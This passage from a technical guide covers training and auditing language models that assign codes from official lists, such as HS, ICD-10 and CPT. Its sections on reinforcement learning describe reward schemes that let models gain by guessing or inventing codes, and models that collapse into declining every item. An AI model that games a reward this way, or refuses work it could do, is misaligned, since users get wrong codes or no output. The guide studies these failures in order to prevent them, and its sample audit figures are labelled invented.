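The escape value also works best if it doesn't begin like a code. A value such as 000000 shares its first digit with every HS code in Chapters 1 to 9, so a model that writes 0 can still either decline or give a code, while any other first digit rules out declining. With NONE, the first token determines whether the model declines.

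Missing information needs a separate value, because the software should respond to it with a question. For HS codes, the grammar could also let the model stop after four digits and add a marker such as `MORE_INFO`. The model could then return 4011 for the Pirelli tyres without guessing the type of vehicle. The tree must also include the residual codes.

The reason should come before the code. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows the code can't influence it and may only justify a bad choice. For the hour of consulting, the reply could look like this:

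```json
{
  "item": "One hour of consulting",
  "reason": "This is a service. The Harmonized System covers only goods.",
  "code": "NONE"
}
```

The sample reply for the indictment put `code` first, which is convenient for a reader. Software can move the fields into that order after the model has finished. The mask should restrict only the code, so that the model can write anything in the reason field.

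Letting the model write a reason before the code creates a small risk that it will run out of tokens before it reaches the code. In Dang and colleagues' test of function calls with a 128-token limit, ordinary masking produced complete, valid JSON only about 95% of the time. Capping the reason's length well below the overall limit prevents this.

The names of the fields can affect the answer. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed the name of a reasoning field from `steps` to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step, and kept the rest of the format the same. On school mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered another's by 12.1. Le didn't test escape values, but a developer has good reason to try several names, such as `reason` and `why_this_code_fits`. The name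 `why_this_code_fits` implies that a code fits, so it might discourage the model from declining.

If the model has a tool for looking up codes, the grammar must allow the model to call it. Lee describes an experiment by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a required JSON format stopped every open-weight model tested from calling tools. The format forbade the bracket that some of those models use to begin a tool call. In a coding system, such a grammar would prevent the model from consulting the official list, so it would have to choose a valid code from memory. The software should therefore apply the mask only after the model has finished its lookups.

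## Training a model to say that no code fits

Small models often don't use an escape value, even when both the prompt and the grammar allow it. Training can change this, but it has to teach two different lessons.

Training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure which code is right. For example, a model working from memory may be unable to produce the code for a rare tumour, even if it can correctly state that one exists. Declining is then better than giving a wrong code but worse than giving the right one. Training can also teach a model to recognize when no code is right. A drug-trafficking indictment, for instance, has no code in the courts' list for civil cases. NONE is the correct answer there, so it should receive the same reward as a correct code in any other case.

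Most of the published methods teach mainly one of these lessons. Ordinary training on code lists teaches neither.

### What training on a code list teaches

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one task, can make a model memorize a code list. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 74,260 ICD-10 codes paired with their official descriptions (*Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*). GPT-4o mini's rate of exact matches rose from 3.35% to 97.48%, and the rates for three Llama models rose from under 1% to almost 99%.

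The test used the same pairs as the training, so these figures mostly measure memorization. On real clinical notes, the Llama models got at most 0.01% of codes exactly right after this training, while the largest had scored 2.36% before it. A second round of fine-tuning, aimed at abbreviations, misspellings and other variations in wording, raised one model to 69.2% on real notes. Hou and colleagues reviewed 535 wrong codes and found that 42% had no support in the note, such as a code for tobacco dependence when the note never mentioned smoking. A set of code and description pairs contains no examples where the right reply is to give no code.

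Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, got a similar result when they trained eight open-weight models on more than 500,000 questions built from German code catalogues. Malformed ICD-10 codes fell to nearly zero, but only 41% to 58% of the codes were exactly right. Part of the shortfall came from ambiguous diagnoses. In a sample of 100, the text determined the exact ICD-10 code for only 70. "Renal tumor of the right kidney", for example, could be malignant, benign or uncertain, and each has its own code. A model trained only on questions followed by codes will pick one of the three.

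Fine-tuning doesn't completely prevent invented labels either. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of topic labels invented labels for 100 of 39,172 test examples. Most of these labels looked plausible, such as "shipping-issue".

Some projects threw away examples that could have taught a model to decline. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, trained a Llama model on artificial notes and raised its F1 for CPT codes from 0.19 to 0.74. They excluded every note for which their software could find no valid CPT code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, ran one version of their experiment on only the 50 most common codes. They dropped every patient record that had none of those codes, although these records could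 have served as examples where no code on the shorter list fits.

The reward in that second project also encouraged guessing. It was the F1 score of the model's codes against the reference codes. A reply without any valid code scored 0, so a guess could never score lower than declining. Software removed invalid codes before calculating F1, so adding an invented code to two correct ones apparently did not reduce the reward.

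### The price of a wrong code

In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, an early method for teaching a model to admit doubt. They asked a model the questions in a training set, checked its answers, and then trained it to add that it was sure where it had been right and unsure where it had been wrong. Because every question had an answer, this teaches a model to admit when it is unsure, but not to recognize when no answer exists. The method also relies on imitation, and Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) write in *Abstain-R1* that models trained to imitate refusals often become formulaic and unreliable when the wording of a question changes.

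Newer methods mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, declining never earns more than guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which changes the rewards to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

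The value of λ determines how sure the model should be before it answers. If its answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for giving it is *p* − λ(1 − *p*). Declining earns 0, so answering is better only if:

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. With λ = 0, it should always answer. The clinic's threshold of 95% corresponds to λ = 19.

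Stating the penalty in the prompt does not seem to have the same effect. Kim and Jung found that small penalties had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues tried much larger ones, telling 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically still declined less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Training with the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. The model declined around 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, so it wasn't declining at random. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics:

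| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Compared with no penalty, the model trained with λ = 1 avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. With λ = 10, the model lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only when errors are very harmful.

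Large penalties are also harder to train with. On the logic puzzles, the model with λ = 10 at one point declined 97% of the easy ones before it recovered, and the model with λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle. The clinic's λ of 19 is close enough to 20 to be a concern.

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest ways to get an answer after a trained model declines a question, but these would be harmful when no code fits. One is to pass the question to models trained with smaller and smaller penalties, ending with one that almost always answers. Another is to ask the same model again until it answers. On the logic puzzles, repeated asking raised one model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. If the question is which civil code fits a drug-trafficking indictment, however, either procedure continues until some model gives a wrong code, so both are safe only for items known to have a code.

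### Why a model can learn to decline everything

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain this kind of collapse and propose GracefulRL, a method that avoids it. They reward a success with 1, a fallback such as declining with *c*, and an error with 0. A model that maximizes its expected reward should then answer only if *p* is above *c*. This is the same rule as before on a different scale, with *c* = λ/(1 + λ), so *c* = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4.

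Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts the model to increase its average reward, *p*_S + *c* × *p*_F, where *p*_S is the probability of a success, *p*_F is the probability of a fallback (declining to answer), and *c* is the reward for a fallback. If *c* is 0.4 and the model can solve only 20% of its problems at the start, it averages 0.2 by answering everything and 0.4 by declining everything. Training can therefore push the model towards declining before it has learned to solve more problems.

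A model that declines almost every time has trouble learning to answer again, because its right answers are too rare for training to reinforce them much. In a simplified setting with three possible outcomes, the strength of the push towards right answers is *p*_S × (1 − the average reward), where *p*_S is the probability of a right answer. If the model declines 99.8% of the time and is right 0.1% of the time, the average reward is about 0.4 and the push is 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006.

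GracefulRL instead maximizes:

(1 − *c*) × log *p*_S + *c* × log(1 − *p*_E)

where *p*_E is the probability of an error. The logarithm of *p*_S falls without limit as *p*_S approaches 0, so the rarer right answers become, the more the model gains from a small increase in them. In the same example, the push towards right answers is about 0.6, roughly 1,000 times stronger. The second logarithm similarly prevents the model from settling into constant errors.

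The logarithm can't help if none of the replies sampled for a problem is right, since training then has no right answer to reinforce. In a maze test, Arora and colleagues got better results by sampling more attempts per problem, especially at high values of *c*. Ordinary training worked only in a narrow range of *c* in the same test. With one standard method, the fallback almost disappeared at *c* = 0.1, progress soon stalled at 0.2, and the model always took the fallback at every tested value from 0.3 up.

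Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using five values of *c* at once. The instructions they added to the problems ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from the AIME, a US school competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

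This is an impressive trade, but the model was already weak at these problems. It solved at most about 18% of them under the cautious instruction, so it must have declined at least 73%. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, although *c* = 0.8 was supposed to represent a threshold of 80%.

The formula may be part of the reason. If the model attempts a problem with probability *a*, and *p* is above 0 but below *c*, the objective is highest at *a* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*). The model then gives a wrong answer with probability *a*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *c*, or 20% of the time when *c* is 0.8. To maximize the average reward, it would have to decline every time. A developer who needs a strict threshold should therefore measure the model's actual threshold after training rather than rely on *c*.

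### Rewarding the recognition that there is no answer

Every logic puzzle and AIME problem has an answer, so those tests measure only the first lesson. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Abstain-R1, on questions with and without answers. One of the questions without an answer asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. The rewards were as follows, apart from an extra point for a correctly formatted reply:

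| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has none |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the correct reason | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | +0.3 |

Another language model judged whether the reason was correct, by comparing it with a reference explanation of what the question was missing.

These rewards teach the second lesson but work against the first. If a model is sure that a question has an answer but doesn't know what it is, it loses a point for saying it doesn't know and nothing for guessing.

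Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples and then used reinforcement learning on a mixture that was about 30% unanswerable. The table shows its results on their own test, next to some alternatives:

| Version | Right, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Declined with correct reason, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
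| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without a penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstain-R1 declined far more unanswerable questions than the original model and answered more of the answerable ones correctly. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions. But the same model scored 67.5% when trained without the unanswerable questions, so learning to decline lowered the score by about ten points. Abstain-R1 also declined one in five questions that had an answer. Declining that often would be a serious problem for a code list where almost every item has a code.

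Without any training, prompting with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the same gain in declining. A developer should try this first.

### Removing the right category from the list

The closest match to an item that no code fits comes from content moderation. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to sort harmful text and images into categories. They randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt. The model had to give the number of the right category if it was still listed, or otherwise recognize that it was missing and suggest a name for it.

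In the category part of the reward, the model earns 0.5 for correctly judging whether the list covers the item. If the list does cover it, the model earns another 0.5 for choosing the right category number. If not, it earns up to 0.5 for proposing a good category name. The model can therefore earn as much when no category fits as when one does.

Yu and colleagues ran the test on seven data sets and removed half the categories from the list each time. ProGuard's F1 for detecting a missing category was between 57% and 68%, compared with 15% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. If half the items had lost their category, a model that declined every item would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. ProGuard's F1 alone therefore doesn't show that it can tell items with a missing category from the rest. It probably did better than a model that declined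 everything, because it also named many categories correctly when the whole list was available.

In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model for a customer-service system. The model had to choose what a customer wanted from three candidates or reply that the request was out of scope. Each training request appeared twice, once with the three most likely candidates and once with three wrong ones, for which the correct answer was "out of scope".

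After training, the model caught 70% of the out-of-scope requests in the company's own data, up from 40%, and its accuracy on in-scope requests rose from 77% to 86%. But about half the requests it rejected were in scope, both before and after training. On three public data sets, accuracy on in-scope requests fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points.

The wrong candidates in these pairs were random, which is a weakness for coding because a model trained on random mismatches may learn to reject only the easy cases. Munot's decision models rejected lists of random options nearly every time but still failed on lists of near matches.

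Careful prompting can also work well on easy lists. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a model that hadn't been trained for the task could choose "Out of scope" when a request was "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". It caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected only 96 of 4,500 others. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) matched names in historical documents to database entries. It found that asking first whether any entry matched helped the model detect names with no entry, but caused too many refusals in a collection where such names were rare. Official code lists with good residual entries are likely to have the same problem, because they rarely lack a fitting entry.

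### How far these results apply to code lists

No published study appears to have trained a model on items that fit no code in an official list and then measured how often it declined such items. Lenz and colleagues came closest. Their training questions included other diagnoses and medical procedures to teach the models what isn't a tumour diagnosis. After training, the models correctly recognized about 99% of the real test items. But all those items were tumour diagnoses, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

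Some evidence suggests that learning to decline transfers between subjects. Mohamadi and colleagues report the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions from many fields. The model's F1 for abstaining rose from 0.47 under a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 under the most cautious one, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size. Abstain-R1 improved less on multiple-choice questions, the format most like a code list. It declined 40% of the unanswerable ones, up from 30%.

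The percentages probably won't transfer to larger models. The newer studies that trained models to decline used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model such as GPT-5.5 already declines well in prose.

Reference answers are also less reliable in coding than in mathematics. Suppose a model always gives the right code but a fraction *e* of the reference codes are wrong. With λ = 4, its average reward is (1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 1 − 5*e*. If 20% of the references are wrong, the model gets no more reward than one that always declines. With the clinic's λ of 19, the same happens when only 5% are wrong. Human coders often disagree, as they did about the job descriptions in Langezaal and colleagues' study, so a single coder's answers would be a poor basis for harsh penalties. The developer should have several coders check the references, or use a smaller λ.

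### A reward table for code lists

The table below combines the two lessons, with λ = 4. It is based on the principles in this section. It is not a published method and would need testing before use.

| Output | A listed code fits | No code fits | One missing fact would settle the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right code, including a residual code | +1 | – | – |
| NONE | 0 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Question about the missing fact | 0 | 0 | +1 |
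| Unsupported code | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Fabricated code | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The first column shows Reinforced Hesitation. In the second, NONE is the right answer. The third is adapted from Abstain-R1 and gives most of the credit for identifying what is missing.

Training penalizes fabricated and unsupported codes equally. If it penalized fabricated codes more, the model could reduce its penalty by replacing a fabricated code with a listed one that is just as wrong, and checking the code against the list would no longer catch the error.

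Full credit for NONE raises the threshold slightly. Leaving missing facts aside, let *q* be the probability that no code fits. Declining then has an expected reward of *q*, so the model should return a code only if:

*p* > (λ + *q*)/(1 + λ)

For λ = 4 and *q* = 10%, the threshold is 82% instead of 80%. Since *p* and *q* can't add up to more than 1, the model should always decline if *q* is above 1/(2 + λ), which is one in six for λ = 4.

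If the trained model declines too many items that have a code, the developer could change the 0 for NONE in the first column to a penalty. In Abstain-R1, such a penalty cut these refusals from 36% to 20%. However, a penalty of 1 would also lower the confidence threshold for choosing a code from 80% to 60% for items that certainly have one, so adding more of those items to the training data may be a better first step.

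With ordinary reinforcement learning on this table, the model could easily learn to always return NONE. If 30% of the training items have no fitting code, doing so earns 0.3 on average, while a model that always returns a code and is right on half of all items earns 0.5 − 4 × 0.5, or −1.5. The developer should teach the model to code well first and bring in the full penalty later, or use GracefulRL. With GracefulRL, NONE should count as a success on items with no fitting code and as a fallback on the rest.

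### Building the training examples

The reward works only if the examples make the model compare the item with the list. Matched pairs do this well because only the list changes between the two examples. These examples use the vein operation. Each prompt presents the menu as the complete list, and NONE is always an allowed answer.

| Operation note | Codes on the menu | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
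| 14 incisions | 37765, 37766, 37799 | 37765 |
| 14 incisions | 37766, 37799 | 37799 |
| 14 incisions | 37766 | NONE |
| Six incisions | 37765, 37766, 37799 | 37799 |
| Six incisions | 37765, 37766 | NONE |
| "Microphleb. L leg x12" | 37765, 37766, 37799 | 37765 |

Removing the right entry from a code list doesn't always create a training example that no code fits. If 37765 is removed but the unlisted code, 37799, remains, then 37799 becomes the right answer. If a developer removes I42.01 (familial-genetic dilated cardiomyopathy) from the diagnosis list, the patient's condition falls under I42.09, the "other" code. Without heading 3919 for self-adhesive plastic film, a screen film belongs in the basket heading for plastic articles. A script that deletes the right entry and changes the answer to NONE in such cases would teach the model to ignore residual codes. A professional coder should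 check which codes still apply after each deletion.

The prompt also has to state whether the menu is the whole list or a selection from it. If 37765 is missing only because a search failed to return it, 37799 is wrong, because CPT does have a specific code. The model should then reply NONE, and the software should search again.

Deleting entries works only when the model can see the list. A model that codes from memory can't tell that an entry is missing, so it needs training examples that fall outside the list, such as criminal indictments for the civil list or consulting fees for the Harmonized System. Rejected material from other projects may also be useful. Cook and colleagues saved the notes they had excluded for lack of a valid code, though many of these may have a code that the software failed to find.

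Near misses matter most because random wrong codes are too easy to reject. A good way to find them is to search the official list for the item and remove the right entry from the results. The six-incision note is a natural near miss for 37765.

Training examples for retired codes need dates. For a September 2026 visit, I42.0 is the right code for dilated cardiomyopathy. For the same record dated October 2026, I42.0 counts as a fabricated code, and the right answer is I42.00 if the doctor gave no type. NONE would be wrong on either date. Pairs like this teach the model to follow the edition in the prompt.

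Most of the examples should have a fitting code, and some of these should have unusual wording, like the abbreviated note in the table. Otherwise the model may learn that strange wording means NONE. If every no-fit menu is one entry shorter than the others, the model can also find the right answer by counting entries, so each deleted entry should be replaced with a wrong one. Yu and colleagues shuffled the numbers of their categories during training so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. A developer can do the same by labelling the candidates with letters in random order and having software convert the chosen letter back into a code.

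## How to audit the rate of invented codes

Invented codes are easy to count because a computer can look up every code a system returns in the official list. Checking how the system handles items that no code fits is much harder, because such items are rare in ordinary work and a person has to recognize them. An audit therefore needs both a random sample of real work and a separate set of items known to have no code.

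Suppose a customs broker uses a language model to give each line of an invoice a six-digit Harmonized System (HS) code or the escape value NONE. Most lines are goods, but a few are services, such as an hour of consulting, and have no HS code. A hospital or tax office could use the same procedure with its own list:

1. Save a copy of every edition of the list that applies, and record the date that determines the edition for each item. Hospital visits from September and October 2026 need two editions of ICD-10-CM.
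2. Save exactly what the model wrote, before any software repairs it, along with the code that finally left the system.
3. Remove differences of punctuation, so that 0205.00 and 020500 count as the same code.
4. Look up every output in the edition for that item.
5. Sort the failures. Check the format first, then older and newer editions, then other lists. Whatever is left is a nonexistent code.
6. Have people compare a sample of the listed codes with the items, and read every item that the system declined.
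7. Run the items that are known to have no code, together with similar items that do have one.
8. Calculate the rates and compare them with limits set before the test.

Removing punctuation is harmless, but restoring zeros can hide an error. If a spreadsheet treats codes as numbers and turns 020500 into 20500, the auditor can safely put the zero back. If the model itself wrote 20500, the output is malformed, and adding a zero would correct the model's mistake. Spreadsheets can also drop zeros at the end of a code, shortening 250.00, a diabetes code in the older diagnosis list ICD-9-CM, to 250. Storing codes as text preserves the zeros in both positions.

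The auditor can't save time by looking up only the rare codes. Most invented codes in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* appeared only a few times, but so did many real ones.

### Rates and their denominators

Each code counts as one output, and so does each NONE.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fabrication per output | Fabricated codes ÷ all outputs |
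| Fabrication per distinct code | Different fabricated codes ÷ all different codes returned |
| Fabrication per item | Items with at least one fabricated code ÷ all items |
| Fabrication per no-fit item | No-fit items with at least one fabricated code ÷ all no-fit items |
| Wrong codes on no-fit items | No-fit items with any code, listed or not ÷ all no-fit items |
| Unsupported-code rate | Listed codes that reviewers reject ÷ listed codes reviewed |
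| Over-abstention rate | Items with a fitting code that the system declined ÷ all items with a fitting code |

Suppose a system returns 1,000 codes and 100 of them are fabricated, so the rate per output is 10%. If those 1,000 outputs contain 300 different codes and 90 of them are fabricated, the rate per distinct code is 30%. The second rate is higher because valid codes repeat more often: the 900 valid outputs contain 210 different codes, while the 100 fabricated outputs contain 90.

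The rate per output is the better guide to how much work the errors will cause. The rate per distinct code is useful to someone cleaning up a table of every code in a database, but it is a poor way to compare audits of different sizes. If the broker doubled the number of invoices, the same common codes would come up again while the model kept inventing new ones, so this rate would probably rise even though the system hadn't changed.

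The rate per item depends on how the errors cluster. If the 1,000 codes came from 250 hospital records and the 100 invented ones were all in 40 of those records, 16% of records would be affected. If no record had more than one invented code, 40% would be affected.

### Checking listed codes by hand

Auditors can find an unsupported code only by comparing it with the item. Paoli, Lanza and colleagues (2026) describe such a comparison in *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*. Their system, which combined a rule-based program with several language models, coded 99 artificial medical reports in Italian. An expert judged each report's codes, and a second expert reviewed the judgment. The panel settled disagreements, with help from a physician on difficult cases.

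The system got 70.5% of diagnosis codes and 78.3% of procedure codes right. These are percentages of the codes the panel thought the reports should have. A missing code counted as a failure, so subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give the rate of unsupported codes.

Some of the errors would be easy to overlook. One report mentioned only a road accident, and the system chose the code for an injured driver. Another recorded autoimmune atrophic gastritis, and the system returned "other specified gastritis" although the list has a code for atrophic gastritis. Paoli and colleagues list overuse of such residual codes among the system's main problems. Reviewers should count residual codes separately, since a system that has learned to avoid inventing codes may be choosing "other" instead.

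The experts in the study started from the system's codes, which is a weakness because reviewers who see a plausible code first tend to accept it. The true accuracy may therefore be lower than reported. It is better for reviewers to code each item themselves before looking at the output. This takes longer, but a blind review of fewer items is more useful than a larger review in which people simply accept the system's codes.

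An auditor can also target codes that are likely to be wrong. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS-OIG) did this with stroke diagnoses that had no matching hospital record. According to Mondaq's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report*, the medical records did not support the diagnosis for any of the 97 patients sampled. A targeted sample finds errors efficiently, but a 100% failure rate among suspicious stroke codes can't be used to estimate the rate among all diagnoses. In an audit of a language model, residual codes and codes that software has repaired are good targets, and their results should be reported on a separate line.

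Reviewers also need a category for items that are too poorly documented to judge. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Podiatrists’ Claims for Evaluation and Management Services Did Not Comply With Medicare* (2025), incorrect coding and insufficient documentation are separate types of failure. A better model may fix incorrect coding but can't make up for insufficient documentation.

### Why a random sample is not enough

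Suppose 2% of the broker's invoice lines are services. A random sample of 1,000 lines then contains about 20 services. If the system invents a code for half of the services and for nothing else, the audit will find about ten invented codes, a rate of 1% per output. The broker might be satisfied with that rate, even though the system invents a code half the time when none fits. A sample of 100 lines could miss the problem, since the chance that it contains no services is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

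A clean result on 20 services wouldn't prove much either. If the true fabrication rate on services is *p*, the chance of seeing no fabricated code in 20 tries is (1 − *p*)²⁰. For a true rate of 10%, that chance is still 12%. The usual convention is to report the rate at which the chance falls to 5%, called the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the clean result, but anything below 13.9% remains plausible. The bound shrinks as the number of no-fit items grows:

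| No-fit items tested, with no fabricated code | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answers. To find 300 services by random sampling, the broker would need someone to read about 15,000 invoice lines. Seeding (adding 300 known services to the test) gives the same bound with far less reading.

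The calculation requires 300 different items. Running 100 items three times doesn't meet this requirement, because the system will probably fail on many of the same items each time. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether the system fails on an item every time or only sometimes.

Seeding also changes the mix of items, so the result isn't the rate in daily work. To estimate the daily rate, the broker multiplies the failure rate on services by the share of invoice lines that are services. If the system gives a code to 20% of services and 2% of lines are services, about four lines in 1,000 will have a code that should not be there. The estimate holds only if the seeded services resemble those on real invoices.

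### Building the seeded set

The best source of no-fit items is the broker's own files, such as invoice lines that staff have set aside as services. Some items should be obvious, like consulting, and many should be near misses, like "repair of a diesel pump". Two experienced coders then label each item without seeing each other's answer or the model's.

One coder can easily be wrong about whether a code exists. Electricity looks like a service, for example, but the HS has an optional heading for it, 27.16. When two coders disagree, a third should decide and cite the rule that settles the question. If no rule settles it, the auditors should drop the item. The audit report should include the number of dropped items, because a set with all the disputed cases removed is easier than real work.

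An auditor who makes a no-fit item by deleting the right code from a menu needs to do the same check. Kim and Jung removed the right answers from 400 questions on mixed subjects and kept only 340, to avoid cases where another option was arguably correct. An audit of a code list may have to discard a larger share of its items, because code lists have many residual entries.

The percentage of items on which two coders agree can be misleading when most items have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

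κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Usman's test of how models fill in forms, a second language model checked the one that scored the prose answers. The two agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.61. Those figures imply that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. An audit report should give both the agreement rate and kappa.

Each no-fit item also needs a control, a similar item that does have a code. The control for "repair of a diesel pump" could be "diesel pump", from the same supplier and written in the same style. Controls for residual codes are especially important, because a system that declines too often will probably decline those first.

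If the audit tested only the 300 services, a system that always returned NONE would get a perfect score. On 300 matched goods, included as controls, its over-abstention rate would be 100%. A combined score would hide this failure, because a system that always declines and one that always gives a plausible code could both score about 50%. The system should have to meet a separate limit on each half.

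Controls also expose broken software. When Usman forced one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to follow a strict output format, it returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials on questions without an answer. It also returned nothing when the answer was available, so Usman treated the empty output as a compatibility fault rather than caution and left the model out of that comparison.

The broker can also take only the pairs in which the system coded the pump correctly, and count how often it gave the repair a code as well. Kim and Jung used this approach to distinguish failing to reject the list from not knowing the subject.

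The seeded items should stay out of prompts and training data, or the system may pass because it has seen them before. The broker also has to keep them out of real customs declarations, for example by running them through an exact copy of the live system.

### Testing the system that people actually use

A model's results in a chat window may not predict its results inside the broker's software. The audit should therefore test the model, prompt, output format, search, decoding restrictions and repair step together, and record the version of each.

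A repair step can bring the final fabrication rate to zero without making the declarations correct, so the auditor needs the raw outputs. With constrained decoding, even the raw outputs contain no nonexistent codes, so the auditor should look instead at the unsupported-code rate and the results on no-fit items. The auditor could also run the same items without the constraint to see whether the model invents codes.

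If the system replies in prose that the software can't read, the auditor should count this as declining but also record a format failure.

The broker should repeat the seeded test after any change to the model, prompt, format or software. A new edition of the list also requires new labels, because an item that had no code may now have one. The broker will need to do this check for the HS 2028 edition before January 1, 2028. Even if results on consulting fees are good, the broker should also test licence fees and freight charges.

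### Setting the limits by cost

The limits should come from what each error costs. Suppose that, as in the clinic example, a declined item costs $5 of somebody's time and an uncaught wrong code costs $100. In 1,000 invoice lines with 20 services and 980 goods, one extra percentage point of each error costs the following:

| Error | Extra errors per 1,000 lines | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Service receives a listed code instead of NONE | 0.2 | $19 |
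| System declines goods that have a code | 9.8 | $49 |
| Goods receive the wrong listed code | 9.8 | $980 |

The first row uses $95 per error because declining the service would have cost $5 anyway. An invented code that a lookup catches costs about as much as a declined item.

For this broker, ordinary wrong codes are by far the most expensive problem. The clinic's 95% threshold also applies here. If more than 5% of codes are wrong, having people do all the coding would be cheaper, assuming they make no mistakes. Services matter less because they are rare. That would change if a false declaration led to a $10,000 penalty, or if half of the invoices were for services.

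The limit the broker chooses determines the size of the seeded set. To show that no more than 5% of services receive a code, the upper bound has to be below 5%. A set of 59 services can pass only with no failures, while a set of 300 can pass with up to eight, which is a more realistic standard for a good but imperfect system.

### A sample audit report

All the figures in this report are invented.

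The audited system is an invoice coding assistant that gives each invoice line one code or NONE, with a repair step that replaces unlisted codes with similar listed ones. It uses the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System, 2022 edition. The audit sample contains 1,000 random invoice lines from October 2026, plus 300 services and 300 matched goods as seeded items. Two coders labelled each candidate for the seeded set and agreed on 96% of them (κ = 0.92), and the broker dropped 14 disputed pairs.

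| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated codes per output, before repair | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Fabricated codes per distinct code, before repair | 27 of 240 | 11.3% | – | – | – |
| Fabricated codes per output, after repair | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | Pass |
| Unsupported codes, not repaired | 8 of 200 reviewed | 4.0% | 7.1% | 5% | Unclear |
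| Unsupported codes, repaired | 20 of 24, all reviewed | 83.3% | – | 5% | Fail |
| Services with a fabricated code, before repair | 12 of 300 | 4.0% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Services with any code, after repair | 67 of 300 | 22.3% | 26.7% | 5% | Fail |
| Over-abstention on matched goods | 6 of 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5% | Pass |

**Decision:** stop automatic filing. Switch off the repair step, revise the instructions for NONE, and repeat the test with new seeded items.

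Each line here gets one output, so the fabrication rate per item equals the rate per output. A broker who looked only at the final fabrication rate would have approved the system, because the repair step had replaced 24 of the 30 fabricated codes in the real work with listed codes. Of those 24 replacements, 20 were wrong.

Switching off the repair step would not be enough, because it accounts for only ten of the 67 services that received a code. The model gave listed codes to the other 57 by itself. The result for unrepaired codes is unclear because the measured rate of 4% is under the 5% limit but its upper bound is not. If the true rate is 4%, reviewers would have to check about 1,400 codes to show that it is below the limit.

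### What happens to the errors an audit finds

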